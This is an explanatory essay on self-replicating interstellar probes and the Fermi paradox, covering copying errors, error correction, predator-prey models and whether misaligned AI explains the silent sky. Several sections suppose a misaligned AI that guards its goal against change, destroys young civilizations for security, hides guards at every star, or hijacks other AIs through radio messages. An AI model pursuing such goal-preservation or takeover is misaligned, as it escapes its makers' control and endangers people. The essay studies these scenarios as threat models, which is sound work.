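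This works for probes that explore the Galaxy once and stop, but less well for machines that have to stay. If a probe at each of 100 billion stars replaces itself every 10,000 years for 5 billion years, there will be 50,000 trillion replications, as many as the cell divisions in five human lifetimes. The comparison with cancer also understates the danger, because a tumour dies with its host, while a single successful mutant probe could spread from star to star.

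Wiley also replied that critics imagine probes that are too stupid. He thought Sagan and Newman had in mind a reckless species only slightly more advanced than ours, which adds self-replication to a simple spacecraft. Tipler's side imagined a far older species whose probes are at least as intelligent as humans and would notice if one of their offspring were dangerously abnormal. Wiley proposed a test: if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans causing the disaster, we shouldn't expect it of the probes either. But the test assumes that the probes are wise as well as brilliant. An intelligent probe with a bad goal would also inspect its offspring and reject any that had lost that goal.

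### When errors break the machine

Copying errors could also make probes harmless. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) takes this idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation of ribosomes works less well than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above a critical level of accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally stay above that level.

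Kowald argued that probes face the same problem with their cutting, welding and soldering. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes the parts for a slightly worse lathe. The software can remain perfect to the last bit while this happens. In his toy model, the share of its original function that a probe retains after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *q* is a number below 1. The time it needs to build the next probe is

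*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*<sub>d</sub>),

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*<sub>d</sub> is the level of function at which building becomes impossible. Kowald assumed a 5 per cent loss in each generation, a breakdown at 10 per cent of the original function, and a first building time of 500 years. His probes fly at a hundredth of light speed between stars 5 light years apart.

| Generation | Light years from home | Function left | Years to build the next probe |
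|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | about 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | about 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | about 14,900 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | about 91,000 |

The probes take 29,000 years to spread through the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to spread through the next 100. Expansion stops at about 225 light years, a distance that perfect probes would cover in 45,000 years. In Kowald's account, many civilizations could each be inside a small sphere of failing probes, with the Earth outside all of them.

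The collapse is built into the model, since any *q* below 1 eventually brings *S* down to the breakdown level. Kowald acknowledged this and accepted that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but he claimed they never would. His claim assumes that the builders have finite lifespans and finite resources. People who live for a few thousand years at most have little interest in results from 200 light years away, since even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to get there. They want probes that replicate quickly, and stricter accuracy means more rejected parts and more inspection equipment. So they choose a standard good enough for nearby stars and accept failure further out.

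This explanation of the Great Silence has the weakness of every argument from behaviour, because one patient civilization is enough to make it fail. The required reduction in loss isn't extreme either. If the loss per generation falls from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the same formula gives about 23,000 generations, which at 5 light years each would cover more than the width of the Galaxy.

Kowald's reasoning is also weakest for dangerous builders. A civilization that wants to eliminate distant rivals does care about distant stars. His first assumption concerns biological lifeforms, but an AI can run for as long as something maintains its hardware. A misaligned AI that values the matter of a star 50,000 light years away therefore has no lifespan that would make it accept probes that fail after 225 light years.

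### Error correction

Ellery argues that accurate copying prevents both mutation and error catastrophe. Ellery and Eiben make the detailed case in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a design study for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. Ellery's group had 3D-printed most of an electric motor for this machine but had not yet printed working electronics.

The simplest form of error correction is to store several copies of the instructions and take a majority vote on every bit. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a rate Ellery and Eiben describe as typical for spacecraft communications. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them have the same bit wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. If a probe with a billion-bit program replicates 100 billion times, a single stored copy would produce 100 trillion wrong bits across the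 Galaxy. Three copies would reduce this to 300 million, five to about 1,000, and seven to an expected 0.0035, so there would probably never be a wrong bit. For the machines that stand guard for 5 billion years, nine copies would achieve about the same.

As copies of the instructions are added, storage grows steadily while errors fall exponentially, and engineers have error-correcting codes that are much more efficient than repetition. Ellery and Eiben suggest using five copies of the instructions with several layers of such codes.

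A machine that replicates does not necessarily evolve. The computer scientist Perry Metzger argued that selection will always operate where competitors pass on their characteristics and resources are limited, and he compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* quotes this argument in order to refute it. Selection also needs differences among the competitors, and identical copies have none. In introducing experiments on digital organisms, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) notes that computer viruses copy themselves very successfully but do not seem to evolve.

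The arithmetic of voting, however, holds only if errors strike each copy independently. A burst of radiation could damage several copies at once, and a fault in the voting circuit could corrupt the result even if all the copies are sound. Ellery and Eiben were less confident in error correction than Ellery was in a later paper. They allowed that it might only slow evolution, and they warned that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

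*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes another safeguard and identifies a related weakness in it. The safeguard is a counter modelled on the caps of our chromosomes, which shorten every time a cell divides. Each machine would carry a tail of blank memory cells and remove one before copying itself, so that its line ends when the tail is used up. But a machine that makes two offspring per generation needs a second counter to stop it after two. If that counter jams, the machine keeps producing offspring, much as a cancer cell keeps dividing.

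The errors Kowald describes occur in metal while the program remains intact, so error-correcting codes don't directly address them. Ellery's answer is precision measurement and calibration. This could work because a probe can check its tools against something that is the same in every star system, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, rather than against its parent's tools. Errors in one generation would then not carry over to the next.

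Codes and calibration can't solve every difficulty. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that furnace linings have to be made in furnaces, and that the few per cent of parts that early designs imported from home were the hardest to make, including semiconductors, bearings and sensors. Over tens of thousands of years in flight, radiation damages metal, solder joints change, and the repair systems age too. We have no experience of machines older than about 50 years. Marinko doesn't think physics forbids replicators, but if he is right about the difficulty, there may be no probes of any kind, whether weapons, mutants or misaligned AIs.

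### A misaligned AI that copies itself faithfully

If engineers solve the copying problem, the danger Sagan and Newman described shrinks, but the danger that a bad goal will persist from copy to copy grows. Checksums and majority votes establish only that a copy matches its original, so they preserve a bad goal as well as a good one.

If each act of copying has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the goal, a probe at the end of 10,000 hops has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still having the original goal. The first probe's descendants would pursue a jumble of goals, and many would have broken down. If the chance of alteration is one in a billion, 99.999 per cent of the probes at the far side of the Galaxy have the original goal. If that goal is harmful, nothing in the copying process would correct it.

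A misaligned AI would also have its own reasons to copy itself accurately. A descendant with different goals would compete with it for the same stars, so the AI would benefit from protecting its goal from change, whatever that goal is. Careless builders might leave out error correction to save money, but a capable AI would add it.

For this to produce a galactic predator, the makers must fail to notice the wrong goal in time, and the AI must be able to build working replicators. Its goal must also give it some use for other stars. An AI whose only goal is a low number of fault reports from one power grid might have no reason to act elsewhere, except to protect itself. The goal must also be stable, and it may not be. Raiden (2016) suggested in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many misaligned AIs might be unstable. Such an AI could have goals that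 contradict each other or change whenever it examines them, and it might become powerful enough to destroy its makers before destroying itself.

An AI like that would end one civilization without threatening the next. The commenter turchin objected that it might launch simple, unchanging probes before it collapsed, and that among 100,000 such AIs at least one surely would. Raiden replied that a probe capable of colonizing the universe would have to be intelligent enough to collapse the same way as its parent. This is plausible if probes have to be as intelligent as Tipler's, but less so if a simpler design can colonize the universe.

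Tipler's probe carries a separate risk, which comes from its AI. Ellery notes that a replicating probe needs a capable AI to function, and that its builders must keep this AI from doing harm. Ellery and Eiben would restrain their lunar machine by preventing it from learning, but a probe could hardly cope with an unfamiliar star system without learning. Wiley's brilliant probes would be safer from mutation, but their builders would therefore have to get a mind at least as capable as their own to pursue the right goal at the first attempt.

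### Three reasons to destroy a civilization

Knowing how a machine became dangerous isn't enough to tell what it will attack. A replicator can kill for the sake of destruction, to get the matter its victims are made of or live on, or to avoid having rivals.

If killing is the goal, the machine's behavior depends on how its target is defined. A machine built to destroy life would cross 100 light years to sterilize a pond, even if the planet had nothing useful on it. It would strike as soon as it found a target, then keep searching, because it could never confirm that no life remained in the Galaxy. It would need to build very little, and once its victims were dead an observer might see only ordinary stars.

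An AI that kills as a by-product would proceed in a different order. The AI that calculates digits of pi would get material for computers from wherever that took the least energy, whether or not a planet was inhabited. Asteroids would take less energy to mine than planets because their gravity is so weak. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms, enough for 240 billion probes as heavy as Freitas's, or more than two for every star in the Galaxy, so an AI that used matter only for probes would never need any from the Earth.

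By-product killing therefore requires a machine that consumes much more, either by continuing after the easy material is gone or by covering the Sun with collectors and leaving the planets in the dark. The speed depends on how fast the industry grows. Starting from one machine, a population that doubles every 500 years would use up the belt in about 19,000 years, and one that doubles every year would do it in 38. Either way, the victims die when the work reaches them, not when the machine first detects them. Work on that scale is conspicuous because it dismantles planets and gives off waste heat, so a machine that kills by accident is the worst candidate for a hidden predator.

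A machine that kills for security targets civilizations that might one day compete with it. A species with its own AI or starships is a more urgent target than one with only radio, and the best time to strike is before the species spreads. The machine doesn't need to consume the planet afterwards, so it can leave little trace apart from the attack. It may not need to kill, because destroying every rocket and advanced computer would also remove the rival. Whether it would also hide between attacks depends on who could still threaten it.

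### Hostility and indifference

The comparison between Saberhagen's berserkers and misaligned AI is sound up to a point. In both cases the makers lose control of a machine that doesn't need them, and they may be its first victims. People can't shame or outlive either kind of machine. A military system that learned too broad an idea of "enemy" would be a realistic version of a berserker.

A berserker is by definition hostile, whereas most misaligned AIs would be indifferent. A mistake in training a system to run a power grid or prove theorems is unlikely to produce one that values the death of strangers. The resulting AI would kill living things that stood in its way and leave others alone. A berserker would attack a harmless civilization even if it lost more than it gained, while an indifferent AI would first weigh the likely losses against the gains. It would hold off if attacking was too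 risky or if it could gain more by trading with the victim.

An indifferent AI that kills to obtain matter would be too visible to explain the Great Silence, and one that kills for pleasure isn't indifferent. A typical misaligned AI would therefore have to be seeking security if it behaved like Benford's patient probes, which leaves the model open to every doubt about whether attacking young civilizations makes an AI safer. A smaller group of misaligned AIs, those that came out of weapons programmes, could attack without any such calculation.

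### A predator sent by radio

The destructive program might not need a spacecraft. In the discussion under Raiden's post, turchin proposed that most new AIs fall victim to an older AI, which sends virus-like messages by some kind of space radio. The messages are so complex that only an AI could find and read them. Once a civilization builds an AI capable of this, the AI decodes the message, runs it, and becomes a copy of the sender.

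A predator sent as a signal would cross the Galaxy in 100,000 years, at least ten times faster than probes at a tenth of light speed. Error-correcting codes suit it perfectly, and it avoids all of Marinko's problems with furnaces and ageing solder because the victims supply the hardware. But the message does nothing unless someone receives it, works out how to run it on a computer its sender has never seen, and makes the mistake of letting it out. A civilization that had no receiver, or that studied the signal without executing it, would be immune. The sender also has to keep transmitting for as long as it wants new victims, which makes the predator an odd explanation for a silent sky unless the signal looks like noise to everyone except the AIs it is meant for.

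## Whether predatory probes would empty the galaxy of other probes

Hart and Tipler's puzzle is about missing probes, so something that removes the probes could explain it even if no civilization died. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes could remove the others. A copying error turns an explorer into a predator probe, which takes its material from other probes, and its descendants hunt the unmutated ones, the prey probes. Kipping says that Sagan and Newman had earlier suggested that some civilizations might build predator probes on purpose.

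A finished probe contains refined metal and working electronics, so it should be a better source of material for a predatory probe than an asteroid. But a predator that uses only other probes can't keep replicating once none are left. Whether the Galaxy ends up empty of probes depends on how the predator and prey populations affect each other, which biologists have modeled with equations since the 1920s.

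### The predator-prey equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at the same pair of equations independently. Volterra was trying to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when there was less fishing. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *my*.

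The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. In the prey equation, *ax* stands for births. Each prey animal, or probe, reproduces at the rate *a*, and the model assumes that it never runs out of food. The term *bxy* stands for the prey that predators kill. It multiplies the two populations because doubling either one doubles the number of encounters. The predators' births, *cxy*, depend on the same encounters but have their own constant, since one kill doesn't necessarily produce one new predator. The term *my* stands for predator deaths, which continue at the rate *m* whether or not there is any prey.

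Both populations hold steady when each one's gains equal its losses. For the prey this means *a* = *by*, so there are *a*/*b* predators. For the predators it means *cx* = *m*, so there are *m*/*c* prey. This pair of values is a fixed point. There is another at zero, where both populations are extinct. The number of prey at the first fixed point depends only on the predators' constants, so if prey probes copied themselves twice as fast, the number of predators there would double and the number of prey would stay the same.

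Populations that start away from the fixed point circle around it. Predators multiply while prey are plentiful, eat too many of them and starve, and then the prey recover. For small swings, one cycle takes 2π/√(*am*) units of time. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* gives an equivalent formula using the characteristic times of the two populations instead of their rates. If prey take 500 years to copy themselves and unfed predators last 2,000 years, a cycle takes about 6,300 years. Cycles this short can't explain the Great Silence as a temporary low point, because hundreds of thousands of them would have passed since the Earth formed.

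### Five hundred stars

In *Predator-prey behaviour in self-replicating interstellar probes*, Forgan (2019) applied these equations to a network of 500 stars in the galactic habitable zone. This is the ring of the Galaxy where stars have enough heavy elements to form rocky planets and are far enough from the crowded, dangerous centre for life to last. Ellery cites an estimate that the real zone contains about 12 billion stars.

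Forgan links the stars in a minimum spanning tree, which connects them all with the shortest total length of links. The tree has no loops, so there is only one route between any two stars. If anything, this should help the predators, because prey can't go around a star that predators have overrun.

Each star has its own populations, which grow, die and exchange migrants with neighbouring stars. In outline, the equations for one star are

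d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *bxy* + prey arriving − prey leaving

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *my* + predators arriving − predators leaving.

The new symbol *K* is the star's capacity, the largest number of prey it can support. As *x* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the prey stop multiplying. This corrects the least realistic assumption in the original equations, that prey never run short of material.

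Forgan counted probes in thousands. He used birth rates of 0.6 for prey (*a*) and 1.0 for predators (*c*), death rates of 1.333 for prey (*b*) and 1.0 for predators (*m*), and a capacity of 20 thousand. If we ignore migration, we can work out where one star settles:

1. The predators hold steady when *cx* = *m*, so *x* = 1.0/1.0 = 1. That is 1,000 prey, or 5 per cent of capacity.
2. The prey hold steady when *a*(1 − *x*/*K*) = *by*. The left side is 0.6 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.57, so *y* = 0.57/1.333 = 0.43, or about 430 predators.

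Without predators, the star would have 20,000 prey. The predators therefore remove 95 per cent of them, which would be a catastrophe for whoever launched the mission. But 1,430 probes remain at the star. If all 12 billion stars in the habitable zone had as many, the zone would contain 17 trillion probes.

The capacity limit also makes the cycles die down. With these values, one swing takes about eight units of time, and after eight swings the populations stray only about a third as far from the fixed point as before. Across the whole network, the settling phase lasted 200 to 400 million years, much longer than the roughly 6 million years probes need to cross the Galaxy but less than a tenth of the Earth's age. Unless the first probes are quite recent, their populations should have settled long ago.

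In Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*, Forgan said the total number of probes could stay very high regardless of how "hungry" he made the predators or how the probes moved around the Galaxy. He concluded that so many prey would survive that predation was "in effect not a solution at all" to the Fermi paradox. His results therefore count against the possible explanation in the article's headline.

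### How much depends on the numbers

In the formula for a single star, the predators' kill rate affects the number of prey less than we might expect. If each predator kills twice as fast but has no more offspring per encounter, *b* doubles and *c* stays the same. The prey remain at 1,000 and the predators fall by half, because each one now kills twice as many prey. If predators instead produce twice as many offspring per encounter, *c* doubles, the prey fall to 500, and the predators rise slightly to about 440. Reducing the prey to one probe per star would require *c* to be 1,000 times as large as Forgan's value.

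However, nobody has measured any of these rates. The figure of 1,000 prey follows from Forgan's choice of *m* and *c*, so it isn't a prediction of how many probes we should find. The more reliable result is that predators that live on prey begin to starve while some prey are left. Even this result describes averages, and in the equations a population can recover from any number above zero, including a fraction of a probe.

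A real population can't recover from less than one individual. Suppose an isolated star starts with 10,000 prey and 100 predators, with Forgan's rates and no capacity limit. In the equations, the prey increase and then crash to a low of 0.3 of a probe. In reality the last prey probe would probably be dead by then, and the predators would starve soon afterwards. Ecologists call this the atto-fox problem, after a model in which a fox population recovers from a density of a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre.

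So predators could wipe out the prey around individual stars, even though this can't happen in the equations. Wiping out prey across the Galaxy would be harder, because prey from a neighbouring star could move in once the predators had starved. The prey would have to die out around every star before any empty star was resettled. Given the distances between stars, this seems unlikely unless something coordinates the predators.

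### Predators that don't need prey

In Forgan's model, predators starve without prey, but it isn't obvious why they should. Their ancestors were built to mine asteroids, and a mutation that makes a probe attack other probes wouldn't necessarily destroy its ability to mine. Chen, Ni and Ong therefore let the predators in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) feed on raw material as well.

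A simplified version of their idea adds one term, *gy*, to the original predator equation:

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* + *gy* − *my*.

Here *g* is the rate at which a predator reproduces by mining. The predator population now holds steady when *cx* + *g* = *m*, so the number of prey at the fixed point is

*x* = (*m* − *g*)/*c*.

If predators reproduce by mining faster than they die, *g* is greater than *m* and the number of prey at the fixed point is negative. With the values that Chen, Ni and Ong used in their fuller model, it is about −7.1. Since there can't be fewer than zero prey, the two populations have no steady level at which they can coexist.

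Even with no prey, the predators grow at the rate *g* − *m*. Their number eventually exceeds *a*/*b*, and from then on they kill prey faster than the prey can reproduce. In the original model, the shortage of prey would then starve the predators and let the surviving prey recover. Here the predators keep mining and multiplying, so the prey die out. The predators continue to grow because nothing in the model uses up their raw material.

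The table adds *g* to the single-star model with Forgan's values. It shows what happens between his case, where predators can't mine, and the case where they can live by mining alone.

| Predators' growth from mining (*g*) | Prey | Predators | All probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 430 | 1,430 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 440 | 940 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| More than 1.0 | 0 | grow without limit | grow without limit |

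The Galaxy is emptiest when predators can almost live by mining but still need an occasional probe. Even then there are about 450 predators at each star. If mining becomes any easier, the prey disappear and the total number of probes starts to rise.

Endless growth is unrealistic, so suppose predators and prey compete for the same raw material, with a combined capacity of 20,000, and *g* is 1.2. Once the prey are gone, the predators level off at about 3,300. Prey arriving from elsewhere can't establish themselves, because predators would kill them about nine times as fast as they could reproduce. This leaves fewer probes than if the mutation had never occurred, but more than twice as many as in Forgan's mixed population.

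Forgan found that prey probes would survive, whereas Chen, Ni and Ong found that they would go extinct. Their result still doesn't support the explanation Forgan was testing, because the predators that replace the prey are also self-replicating probes. Someone looking for probes in the solar system should expect to find predators instead of explorers, and for the Fermi paradox it makes no difference which kind is missing.

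Chen, Ni and Ong also concluded that designers who want the Galaxy explored should keep a probe's ability to forage separate from its ability to recognize its own kind. To shut down dangerous mutants, a cautious engineer might make a probe stop gathering raw material once it has mutated too far to recognize its ancestors as its own kind. But a mutant that can still attack and can no longer mine has only other probes to live on. The safeguard therefore turns it into a predator that depends on prey, which is the kind that holds down the total number of probes.

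The advice is good for the mission but may be bad for everyone else. In the model, the mutants that can mine take over, so people living near their route might prefer the mission to fail.

### Catching the prey

In the equations, predators and prey at the same star meet as easily as foxes and rabbits in a field. Wiley had argued in 2011 that predators would seldom catch up with their prey. Rabbits stop to rest and eat, and they don't keep moving away from where the first rabbit was born. Exploring probes travel outward at top speed, stop only to copy themselves, and send their offspring further outward. A predator can hardly intercept them between stars, and it also has to stop to reproduce.

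*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, by Nicholson and Forgan (2013), repeats the argument that predators will rarely catch the probes they descend from if both have the same maximum speed. Nicholson and Forgan did not test this because their simulations had no predators. The simulations measured how quickly replicating probes could explore a region of 200,000 stars if they picked up speed by swinging past each star, as spacecraft do past planets.

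Wiley pictured the explorers as a disc spreading from the home world, and the predators as a smaller disc that starts later from the site of the mutation. If the mutation happens east of the home world, the predators may cut off part of the east, a region Wiley called a predator shadow. They can't stop the explorers heading west from reaching the edge of the Galaxy. Only predators arising at many places around the home world could confine the expansion. Even then, several civilizations starting from different places could together fill the Galaxy.

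This is a good argument about which probes reach a star first, but it doesn't establish which are there today. Once explorers have filled the Galaxy, they can no longer escape predators by moving to new stars. Wiley accepted that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey. Nicholson and Forgan likewise noted that explorers that stay in a region after exploring it are exposed. If predators spread as fast as explorers, the chase lasts a few million years, which is brief compared with the age of the Earth. Over longer periods, the prey's survival depends on the predators' food supply, as in Forgan's model.

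Predators might also be faster. Wiley considered predators that save time by copying themselves less often, but thought there would be too few of them to pursue prey in every direction. A predator that dismantles finished probes might copy itself more quickly, because its victims have already done the mining and refining. Suppose explorers take 600 years to cover 10 light years, including 500 years to build copies, and predators travel at the same speed but build copies in 50 years. If the predators leave home a million years after the explorers, the leading explorers are by then nearly 17,000 light years away. The predators catch them about 330,000 years later, about 22,000 light years from home.

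Swinging past stars to gain speed could give one side a similar advantage. Nicholson and Forgan estimated, by extrapolating from their simulations, that a fleet using this technique would explore the Galaxy in about 10 million years, compared with 100 million for one using engines alone. A random copying error is unlikely to improve a probe's navigation in this way, but an intelligent hunter could work out the technique.

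### What later work has added

Later papers have mostly relied on these results. Kipping cites Forgan to dismiss the idea that predators might explain the missing probes, and his own model of waves spreading between galaxies includes no predation. In that model, an infected galaxy stays infected, so the model can't show what would happen if one wave attacked another.

Ellery argues that even if copying errors produced predators, the populations of predators and original probes would oscillate without dying out. He cites Chen, Ni and Ong in support of his conclusion that the paradox remains. In their model, however, the original probes die out, so it supports his conclusion for a different reason.

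*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) includes fighting between civilizations. It describes each planetary civilization by its population, environment and technology, and finds that civilizations can collapse when these grow out of balance. When one civilization tries to occupy another's planet, the model uses Lanchester's equations of combat, in which each side loses strength in proportion to its opponent's strength. In the best-known version of these equations, fighting power grows with the square of numbers. If 100 attackers meet 80 equally good defenders and both sides fight to the end, √(100² − 80²) = 60 attackers survive.

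This is closer to an attack on a civilization than anything in the predator-prey models, but the combatants are settlers who want to live on the planet they attack, not machines that destroy its inhabitants and move on.

### Hunters that plan

Robin Hanson summarized Forgan's paper in a tweet as "Berserkers don't explain Great Silence", according to Fourmilab's *CONTEXT* (2021). This claims more than Forgan tested, because his predators eat other probes, while berserkers destroy civilizations. A model of berserkers would need different equations. The term *ax* in Forgan's model makes every birth depend on existing prey, but new civilizations can evolve on planets whether or not any others exist.

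The predators in Forgan's model and in Chen, Ni and Ong's also make no decisions. They never spare prey so that its numbers can recover, wait for a weak moment, or gather at one star before attacking the next. No probe in either model can hide, so encounters depend only on how many predators and prey there are. These assumptions are reasonable for machines that became predators through a copying error, and for such machines the models strongly support the conclusion that predation would leave many probes in the galaxy. A misaligned AI that kills for security would differ from these predators most in what it does when it runs out of victims.

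Suppose instead that an AI keeps a fixed number of guards at every star. They live on starlight and local rock, and kill other probes to prevent competition rather than for food. With Forgan's rates, and leaving out capacity, newcomers multiply at a rate of 0.6 and die at a rate of 1.333 for every thousand guards, so 450 guards would hold the newcomers' population steady. With 900 guards at a star, 1,000 invading probes shrink to one in under 12 units of time, about one and a half of the cycles in Forgan's model. The guards don't starve afterwards, so later invasions shrink at the same rate.

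Predators of this kind could keep the Galaxy clear of all other probes. They would still have hundreds of machines at each star, including the Sun, so the Galaxy would seem empty only if nobody noticed them.

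## Whether a misaligned AI would expand in secret

Guards at every star could explain why the Galaxy looks empty only if they stayed out of sight. A misaligned AI with a use for matter and energy seems unlikely to hide without a strong reason, because the more it builds, the easier it is to see.

### The visibility objection

Robin Hanson raised the problem in passing, while discussing disasters that could stop us from making visible use of the resources in space. The disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, he wrote, "because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the remark and turns it into an argument. (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, an older name for a powerful misaligned AI.) According to this argument, the following statements can't all be true:

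1. Many civilizations have reached about our level of technology.
2. Misaligned AI destroyed most of them.
3. At least some of those AIs went on to use the matter and energy of other stars.
4. If an AI had done this in our part of the universe, we would see the results, or it would have taken the Earth before we evolved.
5. We see no such results, and the Earth is untouched.

If AI explains the silence, there must have been many civilizations that AI destroyed. The AIs must also either not spread or spread without our noticing. A single exception would break the silence, as it would for explanations based on the behaviour of civilizations.

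The objection doesn't show that AI is safe. The post imagines that a planet has a one-in-a-googol chance (1 in 10<sup>100</sup>) of ever producing intelligent life, and that an intelligent species then has a one-in-ten chance of surviving its own AI. AI would be extremely dangerous in such a universe, but the sky would be empty almost entirely because intelligent life is so rare. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a 2010 LessWrong post, drew the stronger conclusion that if life is not unique to Earth, the absence of AIs "burning the cosmic commons" suggests that unfriendly AI isn't the most dangerous risk we face. That follows only if many civilizations built AI, which life on other planets doesn't guarantee.

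The evidence against expanding AIs is the same as the evidence against expanding aliens. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, noted that none of the more than 10<sup>20</sup> old stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so a star's chance of producing one seems to be below about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If obstacles still ahead of us (the "future filter") account for two of those 20 factors of ten, our own chance of spreading is below 1 in 100. An AI that killed us and then spread from Earth would also have passed this filter, so the calculation lowers the chance of that outcome too.

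Katja Grace sharpened the argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI from Earth is going to take over the reachable universe, we must be the first civilization in roughly our past light cone, the region whose light has had time to reach us. Otherwise another civilization's AI would already have rearranged our surroundings. If we are the first, the whole filter would lie behind us.

Grace combined this with the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. On the first, 1,000 civilizations in our region reach our stage and none produces an expanding AI. On the second, only ours reaches this stage, and it does produce one. SIA makes the first 1,000 times as likely as the second. Grace had already used SIA in *SIA doomsday* (2010) to argue that the filter probably lies ahead,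 so SIA points to some future disaster other than an expanding AI.

Philosophers dispute SIA, and Grace noted that its main rival gives opposite answers depending on whether AIs count as observers. Her argument also assumes that an expanding AI prevents later civilizations from arising. An AI that stayed hidden and let later civilizations reach our stage would leave many observers in our situation, so SIA wouldn't make it less likely in the same way.

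### Expansion near the speed of light

A comment under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* proposed that we might have almost no chance to see an expanding AI, even if it were visible in principle. If the AI expands at nearly the speed of light, light from its home star would reach us only slightly before its probes do. We could see the AI only during that interval, and we would not survive the probes' arrival to ask why the sky had seemed silent.

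An AI that starts from the far side of the Galaxy and moves at 99.9 per cent of light speed would arrive only 100 years after its light. If AIs launch evenly through space and time and travel at a fraction *u* of light speed, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, a share 1 − *u*³ of all the AIs whose light has reached us have not yet arrived. This is because the light from an AI launched a billion years ago has reached everyone within a billion light years, but its probes have reached only those within *u* billion light years, a sphere with *u*³ of the volume.

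| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning from across the Galaxy | Share of AIs that we could see before they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,010 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.3% |

Hanson later used similar geometry to explain why we see no "grabby" aliens, his term for civilizations that expand fast, visibly change what they take, and prevent others from arising there. In simulations he describes in *Our Future*, a collection of his blog posts, grabby civilizations control about 40 per cent of the universe on average by the time a new one appears. We could still see none of them, because we would not have evolved in the volume they control. Hanson added that a grabby civilization close enough to see would probably look enormous, so there is little point in building bigger telescopes to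 look for small, distant ones.

This explains why a young civilization sees an empty sky, but not why such a civilization exists as late as ours does. If fast AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available planets early. Another commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected that nearly all civilizations with empty skies would then have lived long before us. If the Galaxy produced one such AI every billion years on average during the 5 billion years before humans appeared, the chance of none appearing in that time would be e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 1 in 150. With one every 100 million years, the chance falls to 1 in 5 billion trillion.

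The commenter who had proposed near-light expansion accepted that we would be an unlikely case if we appeared late, but asked whether we did. Hanson argues that we are early, since many stars will last far longer than the Sun and life could still arise around them. A deadline set by grabby civilizations would explain why we appeared so soon. But his model fits the evidence by making these civilizations very rare, at about one per million galaxies, and having them expand at about half the speed of light. The nearest would be so far away that we wouldn't meet it for about a billion years. AIs that rare might well exist, but they can't have silenced thousands of civilizations in our own Galaxy.

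The speeds are also doubtful. At 99.9 per cent of light speed, a probe carries about 22 times the energy it has at rest. One commenter pointed out that particle accelerators already reach 7,500 times the rest energy, though with particles much smaller than a probe. Stopping is harder. Someone suggested that charged probes could brake in a planet's magnetic field, but a magnetic field only pushes a moving charge sideways and takes no energy from it.

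A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Hidden universal expansion*, thought 50 to 70 per cent of light speed was more realistic because of the time needed for copying, the difficulty of braking, collisions with dust, and the energy required. A kilogram moving at 99.9 per cent of light speed has about 138 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at half light speed. The post's author replied that probes could brake against the thin gas between the stars and that most realistic designs would be much faster than half light speed. If the commenter is right, we should be able to see most expanding AIs well before they arrive.

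*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* avoids the selection problem by supposing that an AI could travel faster than light. The first such AI would take the whole universe before anyone else evolved, so every civilization that looks at the sky would have to be the first or nearly the first. On this view, humans will release the first deadly probes. The post lists several weaknesses in this argument, including that faster-than-light travel may be impossible and that the universe may be too large to fill.

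### An AI that stops after killing its makers

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that advanced AI might be a filter that limits how long any technological civilization can last (Centauri Dreams, *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?*, 2024). According to the summary of his proposal in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), rapid AI development destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they have a stable presence on more than one planet. This could explain why no biological colonists have arrived, but it leaves open what happened to the AIs.

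Perhaps the AIs died along with their makers. If an early AI set off a war that killed everyone, the machines would stop as soon as something broke that only people could repair. The visibility objection doesn't apply to such an AI, because it can't expand. But such AIs explain the silence only if they kill their makers before anyone has built machines that can maintain themselves, and this would have to happen in nearly every civilization, including the cautious ones.

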